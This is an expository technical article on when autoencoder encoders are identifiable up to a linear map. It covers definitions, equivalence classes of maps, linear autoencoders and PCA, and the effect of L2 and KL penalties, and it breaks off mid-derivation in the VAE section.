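# Linear identifiability of autoencoder encoders: when learned latent representations can be recovered up to a linear map

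## Autoencoders, latent codes and what identifiability means

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses each data point into a short list of numbers, its code, and then rebuilds the data point from the code. Engineers use autoencoders to shrink data before another task, and scientists use them to explore unlabeled data, since the codes often arrange the data in a way people can understand.

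Suppose a researcher trains an autoencoder on images of handwritten digits and notices that moving the code in one direction makes the reconstructed digit lean further to the right. She then retrains the network on the same images, changing only the random initial weights. The new codes might also have a slant direction, but a different one, which would be a minor problem. Or slant might now follow a curve that no single direction captures, in which case her finding would tell her little beyond the first training run. Identifiability theorems give conditions under which the codes from two runs must agree, apart from a simple, known kind of difference.

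### Encoder, decoder and code

The network has two halves. The encoder f takes a data point x, a vector of n numbers, to its code f(x), a vector of D numbers. The decoder g takes the code back to a vector of n numbers. For a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels n is 784, and D might be 10. Training adjusts the weights of both halves together so as to make the squared reconstruction error small:

E ‖x − g(f(x))‖²

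Here E stands for the average over the data, and the term inside is the squared distance between an image and its rebuilt version.

The decoder receives only those D numbers about each image, so this layer is called the bottleneck. If D were as large as n, the encoder and decoder could each copy their input and reach zero error. Because D is smaller than n, the network can't copy arbitrary inputs and can reduce the error only by exploiting regularities in the data, such as the fact that digits consist of a few connected strokes.

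The code enters the loss only through g(f(x)). So if f doubles its outputs and g first halves its inputs, every rebuilt image stays the same, and so does the error. Doubling is harmless, but nonlinear networks can also rearrange the codes much more drastically without changing the error, as long as g undoes the change.

A learned code is also distinct from the variables that generated the data. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, use the example of a white square that slides from left to right across a black frame. Each picture contains many pixels, but only the square's horizontal position varies between pictures. That position is the true latent variable z, and the rule that draws the picture from it is the true map g*, so x = g*(z). An autoencoder with D = 1 could reconstruct these pictures perfectly with the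 code f(x) = z, but −z or eᶻ would work equally well, because each value of these codes still corresponds to exactly one position and a flexible enough decoder can undo the transformation.

For the sliding square, z can be compared with the code because someone wrote the drawing program. For photographs or microscope images, z is part of a hypothesis about how the data arose, and there may be nothing to check the code against. Nelson and colleagues therefore distinguish two properties, each defined up to a stated class of maps. Statistical identifiability means that retraining the same model gives the same codes. Structural identifiability means that the codes equal the latent variables that generated the data. An encoder that gave eᶻ on every run would be reproducible, but the researcher would be wrong to read equal steps in the code as equal steps of the square. Her question about slant,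 as posed above, concerns only reproducibility.

### The textbook definition

Statisticians had a definition of identifiability long before anyone applied it to neural networks. A statistical model is a family of probability distributions, one for each value of a parameter θ. In the definition that Nelson and colleagues quote from Casella and Berger's textbook *Statistical Inference*, θ is identifiable if distinct values of θ always give distinct distributions. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, write the same condition the other way round:

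p_θ′ = p_θ implies θ′ = θ

A model is identifiable if equal distributions imply equal parameters, meaning that the map from parameters to distributions is one-to-one. This condition does not depend on any dataset.

A simple example of non-identifiability is a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean a + b. The settings (a, b) = (1, 2), (0, 3) and (−4, 7) all give the same distribution, with mean 3, so even someone who knew that distribution exactly could work out only the sum, not a or b. *The Identification of Structural Characteristics* (Koopmans and Reiersol, 1950) counts a quantity as identifiable if it takes the same value in every setting that generates the same observed distribution, so a + b is identifiable even though neither a nor b is. Likewise, when the observed distribution does not determine the parameters of a latent space model, it is useful to ask which functions of them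 it does determine.

The notes *Partial Identification of Parametric Statistical Models* describe a check for this kind of failure. It uses the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sharply the likelihood of the data falls as the parameters move away from their true values. A zero eigenvalue marks a combination of parameters that the data cannot determine, at least nearby. With N observations of the a + b model the matrix is N times a two-by-two block of ones. Its eigenvalues are 2N, in the direction that raises a and b together, and 0, in the direction that raises a and lowers b by the same amount. The zero stays zero however large N becomes. (The check can raise a false alarm at isolated points. A normal distribution with mean θ³ has zero information at θ = 0, yet different values of θ always give different means.)

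Mixtures fail in a milder way. Take a population in which a fraction π of the values come from a normal distribution with mean μ₁ and the rest from one with mean μ₂, both with variance 1:

p(x) = π N(x; μ₁, 1) + (1 − π) N(x; μ₂, 1)

The settings (π, μ₁, μ₂) = (0.3, 0, 4) and (0.7, 4, 0) give the same curve, because they differ only in which component is labelled 1. Strictly, then, the model is not identifiable. This ambiguity is harmless, and Teicher proved that it is the only one for finite mixtures of normal distributions: the overall distribution determines the components and their weights up to relabelling. The Fisher information matrix has no zero eigenvalue at these settings, because it can reveal ambiguity only in the immediate neighbourhood of a setting, and the alternative solution lies some distance away.

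A researcher has to match up the labels before comparing two runs, even though the ambiguity is harmless. If one run returns (0.3, 0, 4) and another returns (0.7, 4, 0), comparing them number by number will suggest that they differ in every parameter. Averaging them gives (0.5, 2, 2), which is a single bump at 2 and resembles neither. Comparing two autoencoders requires the same step, but more adjustments are permitted than swapping two labels.

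If μ₁ and μ₂ in the mixture both equal 2, every value of π gives the same distribution, so π cannot be recovered. A parameter can therefore be identifiable at most settings of a model but not at others, as Koopmans and Reiersol pointed out in general form. Likewise, a theorem about autoencoders can hold for one data distribution and fail for another, even when the network is the same.

Econometricians gave the idea its general form because they often encountered the problem. The standard example in Koopmans's *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction* (1949) is a market where one observes only prices and quantities. A weighted blend of the true supply and demand equations fits these observations as well as the true demand equation does, so no amount of such data can determine the slope of demand. Koopmans and Reiersol extended the treatment to factor analysis, in which psychologists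 explain many test scores by a few hidden abilities. The weights linking abilities to scores are fixed only up to multiplication by an invertible matrix unless the psychologist adds further restrictions. Koopmans and Reiersol also warned against choosing those restrictions merely because they make the answer unique.

*On Structural Identifiability (1970)*, published in *Mathematical Biosciences*, introduced the phrase "structural identifiability" for the problem of working out a system's internal couplings from measurements of its inputs and outputs. The paper was not about neural networks, but Nelson and colleagues use the phrase in a similar sense.

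### Unlimited data, limited data and bad training runs

All of these definitions assume that the distribution of the observations is known exactly. Koopmans acknowledged that this is unrealistic, since no finite sample can provide that knowledge, but he assumed it to separate problems that a larger sample would reduce from those it would not. In the a + b model with variance 1, the standard error of the estimated sum is 1/√N, about 0.32 with ten observations and 0.01 with ten thousand. More observations reduce this estimation error, but they don't help determine the difference a − b.

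Optimisation adds a further source of disagreement, as the same toy model shows. Suppose we fit a and b by gradient descent on the average of (x − a − b)². The derivatives with respect to a and b are always equal, so every step changes both by the same amount and a − b keeps its starting value. If the true mean is 3, a run that starts at (0, 0) ends at (1.5, 1.5), while a run that starts at (5, 1) ends at (3.5, −0.5). Both solutions fit equally well, and they differ only because the runs had different random starting values.

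Someone who always starts at (0, 0) will get (1.5, 1.5) every time and could easily believe that the model determines a and b. Agreement between runs is therefore weaker evidence of identifiability than it seems, because the runs may share a starting point or an optimiser bias. Adding a tiny penalty on a² + b² to the loss would make the answer independent of the starting point. The loss would then have only one minimiser, very close to (1.5, 1.5), and the model would be statistically identifiable. But if the data came from a process that added 1 and 2, that answer would be reproducible and still not the true one.

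Two autoencoders may learn different codes for at least three reasons, each with a different remedy. If one network has a clearly higher reconstruction error, it probably has not finished training or has got stuck, and the comparison shows little about identifiability. If the codes become more similar as the training set grows, the sample was too small. If both networks reconstruct new data equally well but their codes still differ however much training data they get, the model is probably not identifiable, and the remedy is a different model or a further assumption.

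In practice, researchers can rarely separate the effects of non-identifiability, finite samples and imperfect optimisation. Nelson and colleagues define identifiability over the exact minimisers of the expected loss, so their theory leaves out the last two. They also trained pairs of autoencoders from different random starts on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and measured how far apart the codes remained after the best rotation, reflection and shift. The remaining distance could have come from any of the three sources. Roeder and colleagues tested more directly how closely trained models match the theoretical limit, using models that predict a label or a missing piece of data instead of reconstructing an input. They report that representations from separate runs get closer to being equal up to a linear map as the dataset, the network and the amount of training grow. This is encouraging,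 but the evidence comes from a different family of models.

### From weights to functions

For a neural network the parameter θ is the full list of weights, and in this sense practically no network is identifiable. Consider a network with one hidden layer of m units, where σ is the nonlinear function that each unit applies:

h(x) = v₁ σ(w₁·x + c₁) + … + vₘ σ(wₘ·x + cₘ)

Swapping the first two units, along with their incoming weights w, offsets c and outgoing weights v, changes the list of weights but leaves h(x) the same for every x, because the sum has the same terms in a different order. Ten hidden units can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. With the common ReLU function, which passes positive numbers through and sets negative ones to zero, there are infinitely many more alternatives, because multiplying a unit's incoming weights and offset by any positive number and dividing its outgoing weight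 by the same number also leaves h unchanged. Since all these settings compute the same function, no dataset could distinguish them.

Two trained networks can share something reproducible even when their weights differ. Someone who interprets codes cares about the vector that the encoder assigns to each image, and reordering the hidden units doesn't change that vector. Roeder and colleagues therefore do not require unique weights. They look for identifiability in function space, which they describe informally as the existence of a single global optimum among functions in the limit of infinite data. For an autoencoder, this means studying the encoder f as a function, regardless of the weights that implement it.

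A plain autoencoder doesn't specify a probability distribution for its data, so the textbook condition for identifiability can't rely on equal distributions. Nelson and colleagues instead require the encoders to agree across all parameter settings that minimise the expected loss.

Moving to functions does not remove every symmetry, however. Swapping two units at the bottleneck exchanges two coordinates of the code, which changes f, but swapping the decoder's incoming weights to match leaves the reconstruction unchanged. More general changes are also possible, because in most designs the encoder ends with a matrix multiplication and the decoder begins with one. Multiplying the encoder's last matrix by any invertible matrix A and the decoder's first by the inverse of A changes every code from f(x) to A f(x) but leaves every reconstructed image the same. All these encoders therefore have the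 same reconstruction error. Unless a penalty or constraint rules out some choices of A, the codes can be determined at best up to an invertible matrix, which is linear identifiability.

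## Stating precisely which encoders count as the same

Since f and A f allow equally good reconstructions, a theorem about plain autoencoders has to treat the two encoders as one solution. If encoder 1 counts as the same as encoder 2, and 2 as the same as 3, then 1 must also count as the same as 3. Otherwise it makes no sense to speak of "the" solution.

### Equivalence relations

A relation ~ between parameter settings is an equivalence relation if it meets three conditions:

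- It is reflexive: θ ~ θ for every θ.
- It is symmetric: if θ ~ θ′, then θ′ ~ θ.
- It is transitive: if θ ~ θ′ and θ′ ~ θ″, then θ ~ θ″.

Such a relation sorts settings into classes, with each setting in exactly one class. For the mixture of two normal distributions in the previous section, the relation is "the same up to relabelling", and (0.3, 0, 4) and (0.7, 4, 0) make up one class.

Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, define a model as identifiable up to ~ if

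p_θ = p_θ′ implies θ ~ θ′

Replacing ~ with the equals sign gives the textbook definition. They add that the converse often holds too, so that θ ~ θ′ also implies p_θ = p_θ′. Checking the converse rules out identifiability claims that are true only because the relation is too broad. If every parameter setting counted as equivalent to every other, any model would be identifiable up to that relation, even the normal distribution with mean a + b. The informative relation for that model is "has the same sum", which satisfies both implications.

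### One invertible matrix for all the data

For encoders, linear identifiability uses this relation: f′ ~ f if there is an invertible D by D matrix A such that

f′(x) = A f(x) for every x in the data

The same matrix A has to work for every x. If A could change from one data point to the next, the condition would rule out almost nothing, because for any two nonzero vectors there is an invertible matrix that maps one to the other.

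As a running example, let D = 2 and let A have the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). This matrix adds the second coordinate to the first:

A (c₁, c₂) = (c₁ + c₂, c₂)

An image with the code (1, 0) keeps it, while an image with the code (0, 1) now gets (1, 1).

Roeder and colleagues prove that a relation of this kind meets all three conditions. (Their models contain a second network, for the thing to be predicted, and they require an invertible matrix there as well.) The proof is short:

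- For reflexivity, take A to be the identity matrix, which leaves f unchanged.
- For symmetry, multiply both sides by the inverse, which gives f(x) = A⁻¹ f′(x). In the example, A⁻¹ has the rows (1, −1) and (0, 1), and it takes (1, 1) back to (0, 1).
- For transitivity, suppose that f″(x) = B f′(x). Then f″(x) = BA f(x), and BA is invertible because A⁻¹B⁻¹ undoes it. Applying the example matrix twice gives the rows (1, 2) and (0, 1).

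Symmetry fails if A can be singular, meaning that it has no inverse. Let S have the rows (1, 1) and (0, 0), so that S (c₁, c₂) = (c₁ + c₂, 0). Then S sends both (1, 0) and (0, 1) to (1, 0). If two images have the codes (1, 0) and (0, 1) under f, they have the same code under f′, and no map can separate them again. Declaring that the relation holds in both directions would make all encoders equivalent. This is because the zero matrix turns every encoder into the one that outputs zero for all images, so every encoder would be equivalent to that one and, by transitivity, to every other encoder.

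If f′ = A f, the decoder g′ = g∘A⁻¹ keeps the reconstructions the same, where ∘ means "applied after". In the example, g′(c₁, c₂) = g(c₁ − c₂, c₂), so if g draws a certain digit from the code (0, 1), g′ draws the same digit from (1, 1). But equal reconstructions determine g′ only at codes that f′ produces. Two decoders can differ at other codes without changing the loss, which matters to someone who picks a point in the latent space and decodes it.

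### Other classes of maps

Invertible matrices are only one possible choice. Any class H of maps gives an equivalence relation if it is a group, meaning that it contains the identity, the inverse of each of its members and the composition of any two. Rotations by at most 10 degrees are not a group, because two of them in a row can make a rotation of 20 degrees. Invertible matrices without negative entries are not a group either, because the example matrix A has no negative entries but its inverse contains −1.

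The usual equivalence classes are listed below, from the weakest claim to the strongest. A larger class gives a weaker claim because its encoders can differ in more ways.

| Class of maps | Form | Freedom left | Includes the example A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any bijection | f′ = h(f), with h one-to-one and onto | Any bending or reshuffling that keeps different codes different | Yes |
| Affine | f′ = A f + b, with A invertible | Stretching, shearing, rotation, reflection and a shift | Yes |
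| Linear | f′ = A f, with A invertible | The same, without the shift | Yes |
| Rigid | f′ = Q f + b, with Q a rotation or reflection | Rotation, reflection and a shift | No |
| Signed permutation | f′ = P f, with one entry of 1 or −1 in each row and column of P | The order and the signs of the coordinates | No |

With D = 10, an affine map has 110 free parameters, a linear map has 100, and a rigid map has 55. Signed permutations have none, but there are about 3.7 billion of them.

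The example A isn't rigid because it changes distances. The codes (1, 0) and (0, 1) are √2 (about 1.41) apart, but the new codes (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 1 apart. So if two perfectly trained encoders differ by this A, the model is not identifiable up to rigid maps, though it may still be identifiable up to linear maps.

There is a wrinkle in the ordering. Nelson and colleagues treat the rigid maps as a subset of the linear ones, but a rigid map can include a shift, and no matrix can produce one, since every matrix sends zero to zero. The ordering becomes correct once the codes are centred. If f′ = A f + b, and m and m′ are the mean codes of the two encoders, then m′ = A m + b, and subtraction gives

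f′(x) − m′ = A (f(x) − m)

Centring the latent representations removes the shift b. The layers around the bottleneck usually include offsets, so a plain autoencoder can generally shift its latent representations without changing its reconstructions. Before centring, the accurate claim is therefore identifiability up to an affine map.

Not every class in the literature fits on this ladder. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) uses an electrical circuit with four factors: temperature T, resistance R, current I and voltage V. The codes (2T, −R, 0.5I, 3V) differ from the factors only by rescaling and sign, which is a stronger result than recovery up to a linear map. The codes (tanh T, R³, ∛I, sinh V) keep each factor in its own coordinate but transform it nonlinearly, so they match the factors up to "elementwise nonlinear" maps. Neither this class nor the class of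 linear maps contains the other, since the example A is linear but mixes coordinates, while the map from the factors to these codes is elementwise but not linear.

A theorem can also combine a matrix with functions of the individual latent variables. In *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2020) state one result as equality up to an invertible matrix, but their matrix acts on functions Tᵢ(zᵢ) of the latent variables. If Tᵢ(zᵢ) = zᵢ², for instance, the matrix relates the squares of the variables. The meaning of "up to a linear map" in a theorem therefore depends on what the matrix multiplies.

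The symmetries of the model limit how strong a class we can choose. Khemakhem and colleagues give the example of a latent variable model, of the kind that variational autoencoders fit, whose codes follow a spherical Gaussian distribution. Rotating the codes leaves that distribution unchanged, and the decoder can undo the rotation, so the distribution of the data also stays the same. Identifying such codes up to signed permutations therefore requires a further assumption. The example A is not a symmetry of this model, because it would change the covariance matrix of the codes from the identity to one with rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). A plain autoencoder with no penalty on the codes does not rule out A.

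### Agreement between runs, within a tolerance

Two trained encoders never match exactly, so Nelson and colleagues build an allowed error ε into their definitions. Their statistical definition starts from a data distribution P and a loss for each parameter setting θ in a set Θ. The encoder for the setting θ is f_θ. Call a setting a minimiser if no other setting has a lower expected loss under P. The model is statistically ε-nearly identifiable up to a group H if, for every pair of minimisers θ and θ′, some h in H satisfies

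‖f_θ − h∘f_θ′‖ ≤ ε

With ε = 0 and H the invertible matrices, this is linear identifiability.

The double bars denote the largest distance between matching codes anywhere in the data, ignoring only sets of data points with probability zero. This is a demanding measure of error. Suppose there are a thousand equally likely images and, after applying the map h, the matching codes are identical for 999 of them and 5 apart for the last. The error in the definition is 5, while the average error is 0.005. Nelson and colleagues report averages when they compare trained models, and for pretrained models they divide those averages by the latent diameter, the largest distance between any two codes. These averages are useful for comparing models, but a small average does not imply a small ε in the definition.

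Being close is also not an equivalence relation, even when H is a group, because errors can accumulate. Suppose f lies within 0.1 of A f′, and f′ lies within 0.1 of B f″. The example matrix A can stretch a difference by a factor of up to 1.62, so we can guarantee only that f lies within 0.1 + 0.162 = 0.262 of AB f″. The definition avoids this problem by applying the same bound directly to every pair of minimisers.

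For a plain autoencoder and the linear class, a further problem with a positive tolerance ε is that the error grows with the scale of the codes, which the loss does not fix. Suppose f and f′ are minimisers and the best matrix from f′ to f leaves an error of 0.1. Then 10f is also a minimiser, and the best matrix from f′ to 10f leaves an error of 1. For 1,000f the error is 100. The definition covers all minimisers, so no finite ε can satisfy it unless the original error was zero. A tolerance is meaningful only if the scale of the codes is fixed, for example by a penalty in the loss or by whitening, or if the error is divided by the size of the latent space.

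### Agreement with the true latent variables

The structural definition compares each encoder with the truth. Nelson and colleagues write u(x) for the latent value that makes the data point x most probable. When x = g*(z) without noise and g* never gives two latent values the same data point, u(x) is simply z. The model ε-nearly identifies u up to H if, for every minimiser θ, some h in H satisfies

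‖h∘f_θ − u‖ ≤ ε

Structural identifiability implies statistical identifiability. Nelson and colleagues show that if h brings f_θ within δ of u, and h′ brings f_θ′ within δ of u, then applying h′ and then h⁻¹ to f_θ′ brings it within 2Cδ of f_θ, where C limits how much the maps can magnify an error. Rigid maps don't magnify errors, so C = 1, and a δ of 0.05 means the encoders differ by at most 0.1 after this alignment. Invertible matrices can magnify errors by any factor, so for the linear class the argument gives no useful bound unless δ is zero or the matrices are restricted.

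The implication doesn't run the other way. Nelson and colleagues illustrate this with linear regression fitted to data that don't follow a line. To put numbers on it, let x be uniform between 0 and 1 and let y = x² plus noise with mean zero. With unlimited data, least squares always returns the same line,

y = x − 1/6

The fitted line has slope 1 on every run, so its slope is statistically identifiable. But the true curve's slope varies, from 0 at x = 0 to 2 at x = 1. At x = 0.5 the line predicts 0.33, while the true average is 0.25, and repeating the fit would never reveal this error.

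The fitted line is meaningful because it is the straight line closest to the curve, and Nelson and colleagues count it as structurally identifiable. This seems right, but which line is closest depends on where the data lie. If x is uniform between 1 and 2 instead, the fitted slope becomes 3, although the rule that produces y hasn't changed.

The same can happen with autoencoders. Suppose every run returns the codes M (z₁³, z₂), with a different invertible matrix M each time. The codes from any two runs then differ only by an invertible matrix, so the encoder is linearly identifiable in the statistical sense. Yet if z₁ varies continuously, no matrix turns these codes into (z₁, z₂). Nelson and colleagues describe a related possibility for masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of their input. Because the hidden parts often can't be predicted perfectly, training might produce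 a stable encoder that corresponds to an approximation of the true map g* rather than g* itself.

Ahuja, Hartford and Bengio (2021), in *Properties from Mechanisms*, give an exact structural definition that is stated directly for encoders. They assume that g* is one-to-one, so that the true encoder is its inverse g*⁻¹, and that the autoencoder reconstructs the data perfectly. The learned encoder identifies the true one up to a class of bijections if some a in the class satisfies

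f = a∘g*⁻¹, or equivalently g = g*∘a⁻¹

If the class contains only permutations, the codes are the true latent variables, possibly in a different order. If it contains all invertible matrices, then f(x) = A z for some invertible matrix A. In the running example, an image whose latent variables are (0, 1) gets the code (1, 1).

Ahuja and colleagues derive the class of maps between equivalent encoders from their assumptions about the data. In one example, the data are video frames of bouncing balls, and the learner is given the laws of motion. Changing units from metres to inches is compatible with those laws, so the class includes that map. It excludes maps that warp the positions, because they would make the predicted motion wrong. Without such information, the class for a plain autoencoder with a flexible enough encoder and decoder consists of all bijections.

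### Codes of different dimension

All of this assumed that the two encoders have the same D. If one has two coordinates and the other three, the matrix between them is not square and can't have a two-sided inverse. Still, the encoders may agree in every way that matters. Suppose f(x) = (c₁, c₂) and

f′(x) = (c₁, c₂, c₁ + c₂)

The codes of f′ all lie in a plane inside three-dimensional space. A matrix maps each code of f to its point in that plane, and dropping the third coordinate recovers the code of f. The relation is linear, and it is invertible if we consider only points in the plane.

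Marconato and colleagues turn this into a general definition for models that predict the next word. They project the two models' codes onto subspaces of equal dimension and require an invertible linear map between the projections. In one example, the first model's codes fill three dimensions, but only their position in a certain plane affects the predictions. The second model's codes are two-dimensional, and the linear map relates them to the first model's codes projected onto that plane.

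A claim that two encoders are linearly related on a subspace can be too easy to satisfy. It would be true on a one-dimensional subspace even if two 512-coordinate encoders shared only a single direction. The claim therefore has to state the subspace's dimension and the rule for choosing it, and that rule should not simply be "wherever the two encoders agree".

Joshi and colleagues select coordinates instead of subspaces. They require some of the codes to recover some of the factors, and they ignore the remaining codes. This suits claims about individual coordinates, but it can miss a linear relation. For example, if f(x) = c and f′(x) = (c + n, n), where n varies independently of c, neither coordinate of f′ is a linear function of c, but the first minus the second equals c.

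Their circuit also shows that a smaller code can hold all the information without being linearly equivalent to the factors. Resistance depends on temperature through R = R₀(1 + α(T − T₀)), where R₀, α and T₀ are constants, and voltage follows from V = IR. The four factors therefore have only two degrees of freedom, and the code (T, I) determines all four. An affine map can compute R from this code but can't in general compute V, because V contains the product of I and T.

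Even when both encoders have the same D, the matrix between them is unique only if the codes span all D dimensions. If every code of f has the form (t, 0), the identity matrix, the example matrix A and the singular matrix S from earlier all leave every code unchanged. The data then determine how the matrix acts along that line, but not how it acts in the other direction.

### What a complete claim contains

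"This encoder is linearly identifiable" is therefore an incomplete statement. The definitions of Nelson and colleagues require six items:

- The data distribution. In the regression example, moving x from the interval between 0 and 1 to the one between 1 and 2 changed the stable slope from 1 to 3.
- The model class, including D and any constraint on the decoder. The autoencoders that Nelson and colleagues trained on MNIST had D = 2, orthogonal weight matrices and no offsets, and a result for them need not carry over to an unconstrained network.
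- The loss, with every penalty term, since a penalty can remove solutions that would otherwise tie.
- The representation, meaning which layer supplies the codes and whether they are centred or whitened. For networks that predict through a softmax output, for instance, the classical linear theorem covers only the last layer before the output.
- The class of maps, and whether they connect one run to another or a run to the true latent variables.
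- The tolerance, together with the way of measuring distance and the scale of the codes. In the near-isometry theorem of Nelson and colleagues, ε depends on how much the decoder distorts distances, so it can't be chosen freely.

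## Linear autoencoders, where the answer is known exactly

When the encoder and the decoder are each a single matrix, we can write down every optimal encoder. We can then see how much about the encoder is determined by reconstruction alone, and how much more is determined by each additional term in the loss.

The encoder is f(x) = Fx and the decoder is g(c) = Gc, where F is a D by n matrix and G is an n by D matrix. The data have mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. The eigenvectors u₁, …, uₙ of Σ are perpendicular unit vectors, and they are the principal directions that principal component analysis (PCA) computes. The data have variance λᵢ along uᵢ, with λ₁ ≥ … ≥ λₙ.

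### Every optimal solution

The theorem needs two assumptions. Σ must be invertible, so that every λᵢ is positive, and there must be a gap after the first D eigenvalues, so that λ_D > λ_(D+1). Let U be the matrix whose columns are u₁, …, u_D. Then the optimal pairs are exactly

G = U C and F = C⁻¹ Uᵀ

where Uᵀ is the transpose of U and C is any invertible D by D matrix. Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, proved this for the case where all the eigenvalues differ. The derivation below starts with their first step and then follows Schwab, Westermann and Zech (2026), in *Operator Surrogates*, whose argument needs only the one gap.

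1. Fix a decoder G with linearly independent columns. Its outputs fill a D-dimensional subspace V, and the point of V closest to x is the orthogonal projection of x onto V. Only one code produces that point, namely (GᵀG)⁻¹Gᵀx, so the best encoder for this decoder is F = (GᵀG)⁻¹Gᵀ.
2. By Pythagoras, the average error is the total variance of the data minus the variance of their projection onto V. The best V therefore captures the most variance.
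3. Let wⱼ be the squared length of the projection of uⱼ onto V. The captured variance is λ₁w₁ + … + λₙwₙ, each wⱼ lies between 0 and 1, and together they add up to D. The sum is largest when the first D weights are 1 and the others are 0. The gap makes this the only solution, since moving any weight to a later direction loses variance. A weight of 1 means that uⱼ lies in V, so V is the space spanned by u₁, …, u_D.
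4. The columns of G form a basis of that space, so G = UC for some invertible C. Putting this into the formula from step 1 gives F = (CᵀC)⁻¹CᵀUᵀ = C⁻¹Uᵀ.

The smallest possible error is the sum of the unused eigenvalues, λ_(D+1) + … + λₙ. A decoder with linearly dependent columns has a larger error, because its outputs span fewer than D dimensions and every missing direction has positive variance.

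If a second optimal encoder has the matrix C′, then F′ = (C′⁻¹C)F, so the two encoders differ by an invertible matrix. Conversely, for any invertible A, choosing C′ = CA⁻¹ gives F′ = AF. The encoder is therefore linearly identifiable, and no smaller class of maps relates all the optimal encoders. If the layers have offsets, the class grows to the invertible affine maps, as Schwab and colleagues point out.

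Step 1 does not depend on the encoder being linear, so with a linear decoder and squared error, a flexible nonlinear encoder would produce the same codes.

### A worked example

Let the covariance be diag(9, 4, 1), so that the coordinates x₁, x₂ and x₃ are uncorrelated with variances 9, 4 and 1, and let D = 2. One optimal solution keeps the first two coordinates:

f(x) = (x₁, x₂) and g(c) = (c₁, c₂, 0)

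Applying the matrix A from the previous section, with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), gives another:

f′(x) = (x₁ + x₂, x₂) and g′(c) = (c₁ − c₂, c₂, 0)

Both reconstruct x as (x₁, x₂, 0), so both have a mean squared error of 1, the variance of x₃. But their codes differ, since the coordinates of f are uncorrelated with variances 9 and 4, while those of f′ have variances 13 and 4 and a correlation of 0.55.

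Keeping x₁ and x₃ instead would give an error of 4, and keeping x₂ and x₃ an error of 9. Baldi and Hornik showed that these inferior choices are saddle points and that every local minimum of the loss is global. For example, if we keep x₁ and tilt the second direction from x₃ towards x₂ by an angle θ, the error is 4 − 3 sin²θ, which falls as θ moves away from zero. Two linear autoencoders trained for long enough with small enough steps should therefore reach the same error, and any difference between their codes comes from C.

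Baldi and Hornik expected C to look rather random after ordinary training, and suggested that this was why researchers had missed the connection with PCA in earlier simulations. The hidden units in those simulations seemed to contribute equally, with none devoted to the first principal direction.

### When eigenvalues tie

If the covariance is diag(9, 4, 4), again with D = 2, the encoders (x₁, x₂) and (x₁, x₃) both have error 4. But x₃ is not a linear function of x₁ and x₂, so no matrix turns one encoder into the other, and linear identifiability fails.

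Retraining on a single dataset would hide this failure. In a finite sample the two variances are almost never exactly equal, so every run on that sample learns the same direction in the plane of x₂ and x₃. A new sample would give a different direction. Nearly equal variances cause similar trouble in practice, even though the theorem holds in that case.

A tie among the first D eigenvalues does not affect this result. With diag(4, 4, 1), the best subspace is still the plane of x₁ and x₂, and any two optimal encoders differ by an invertible matrix. The tie matters only for the stronger claims below, which concern individual directions.

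If Σ isn't invertible, for instance because some pixels are black in every image, the encoder's weights on those pixels are arbitrary, but they don't affect the codes of the data. Baldi and Lu (2011) handle this case in *Complex-Valued Autoencoders* by restricting the problem to the subspace that the data span.

### An L2 penalty leaves a rotation or reflection

Plaut (2018) reported that a trained linear autoencoder reveals the principal directions themselves, through the singular value decomposition of its decoder. For the plain loss this can't be right, since C can be anything. Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019), in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*, found the explanation in the code: the training had used the common L2 penalty, which adds

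α (‖F‖² + ‖G‖²)

to the loss, where ‖F‖² is the sum of the squared weights in F. Plaut's theorem was withdrawn after they got in touch, but the observation was correct for the loss that the code actually minimised. Weight decay is easy to leave out of a description of a model, and here it changes which claim is true.

In the worked example, the squared weights add up to 4 in the first solution and 6 in the sheared one. With α = 0.5, their total losses are 3 and 4, so the losses are no longer equal. Rotating the first solution's codes leaves its total loss at 3, because a rotation does not change the sum of squared weights.

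Kunin and colleagues proved that at every critical point of the penalised loss the encoder is the transpose of the decoder. If the first D eigenvalues all exceed α, the optimal encoders are

F = Q (I − αΛ⁻¹)^½ Uᵀ

where Λ is the diagonal matrix of those eigenvalues and Q is any orthogonal matrix, meaning a rotation or reflection. Any two optimal encoders therefore differ by an orthogonal matrix. In the example with α = 0.5, one of them is f(x) = (0.97x₁, 0.94x₂), and the total loss is 2.91. The penalty shrinks weak directions more than strong ones, and it removes a direction altogether once its eigenvalue falls below α. With α = 5 the second coordinate would disappear from the code, however much data there was.

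Penalising the product with α‖GF‖², instead of penalising F and G separately, also shrinks the reconstructions, but this penalty depends only on GF, so all invertible matrices remain possible. Kunin and colleagues show that a linear denoising autoencoder, which learns to rebuild clean data from noisy inputs, has this kind of penalty. So adding noise to the inputs doesn't rule out any of these matrices either. When they trained all three versions on 10,000 MNIST images with D = 9, only the decoder trained with separate penalties had singular vectors that matched the principal directions, up to sign.

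*Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually* (2020) analyses a penalty with a different strength for each latent unit, which removes the rotation as well. If the strengths are 0.5 and 0.8 in our example, the lowest loss is 3.41 when the unit with the weaker penalty encodes x₁, and 3.47 for the opposite assignment. Mixtures of the two are not optimal either. This fixes the axes and their order, leaving only the signs undetermined. However, the difference in loss is small, so a run that stops early may still have rotated codes.

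### Why the KL term breaks the symmetry

A variational autoencoder (VAE) assigns each data point a probability distribution over codes instead of a single code. In the linear version studied by Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, this is a normal distribution with mean Fx and a diagonal covariance matrix S. The decoder multiplies a code by G and adds noise of variance σ² in every direction. The training objective, known as the ELBO, rewards accurate reconstruction and subtracts a KL divergence, which measures how far the code distribution is from a standard normal distribution. For a code distribution with mean m and covariance S, the KL term is

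½ (‖m‖² + tr S − log det S − D)

where tr S is the sum of the diagonal entries of S and det S is its determinant.

Doubling the codes changes this term, so they can no longer be rescaled freely. A rotation changes neither ‖m‖² nor the terms in S. If S could be any covariance matrix, the codes would therefore be determined up to an orthogonal map, as with the L2 penalty.

The restriction to a diagonal S removes the rotation. Given the decoder, probability theory determines the exact distribution of the code behind each x, called the posterior. Its covariance is

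σ² (GᵀG + σ²I)⁻¹

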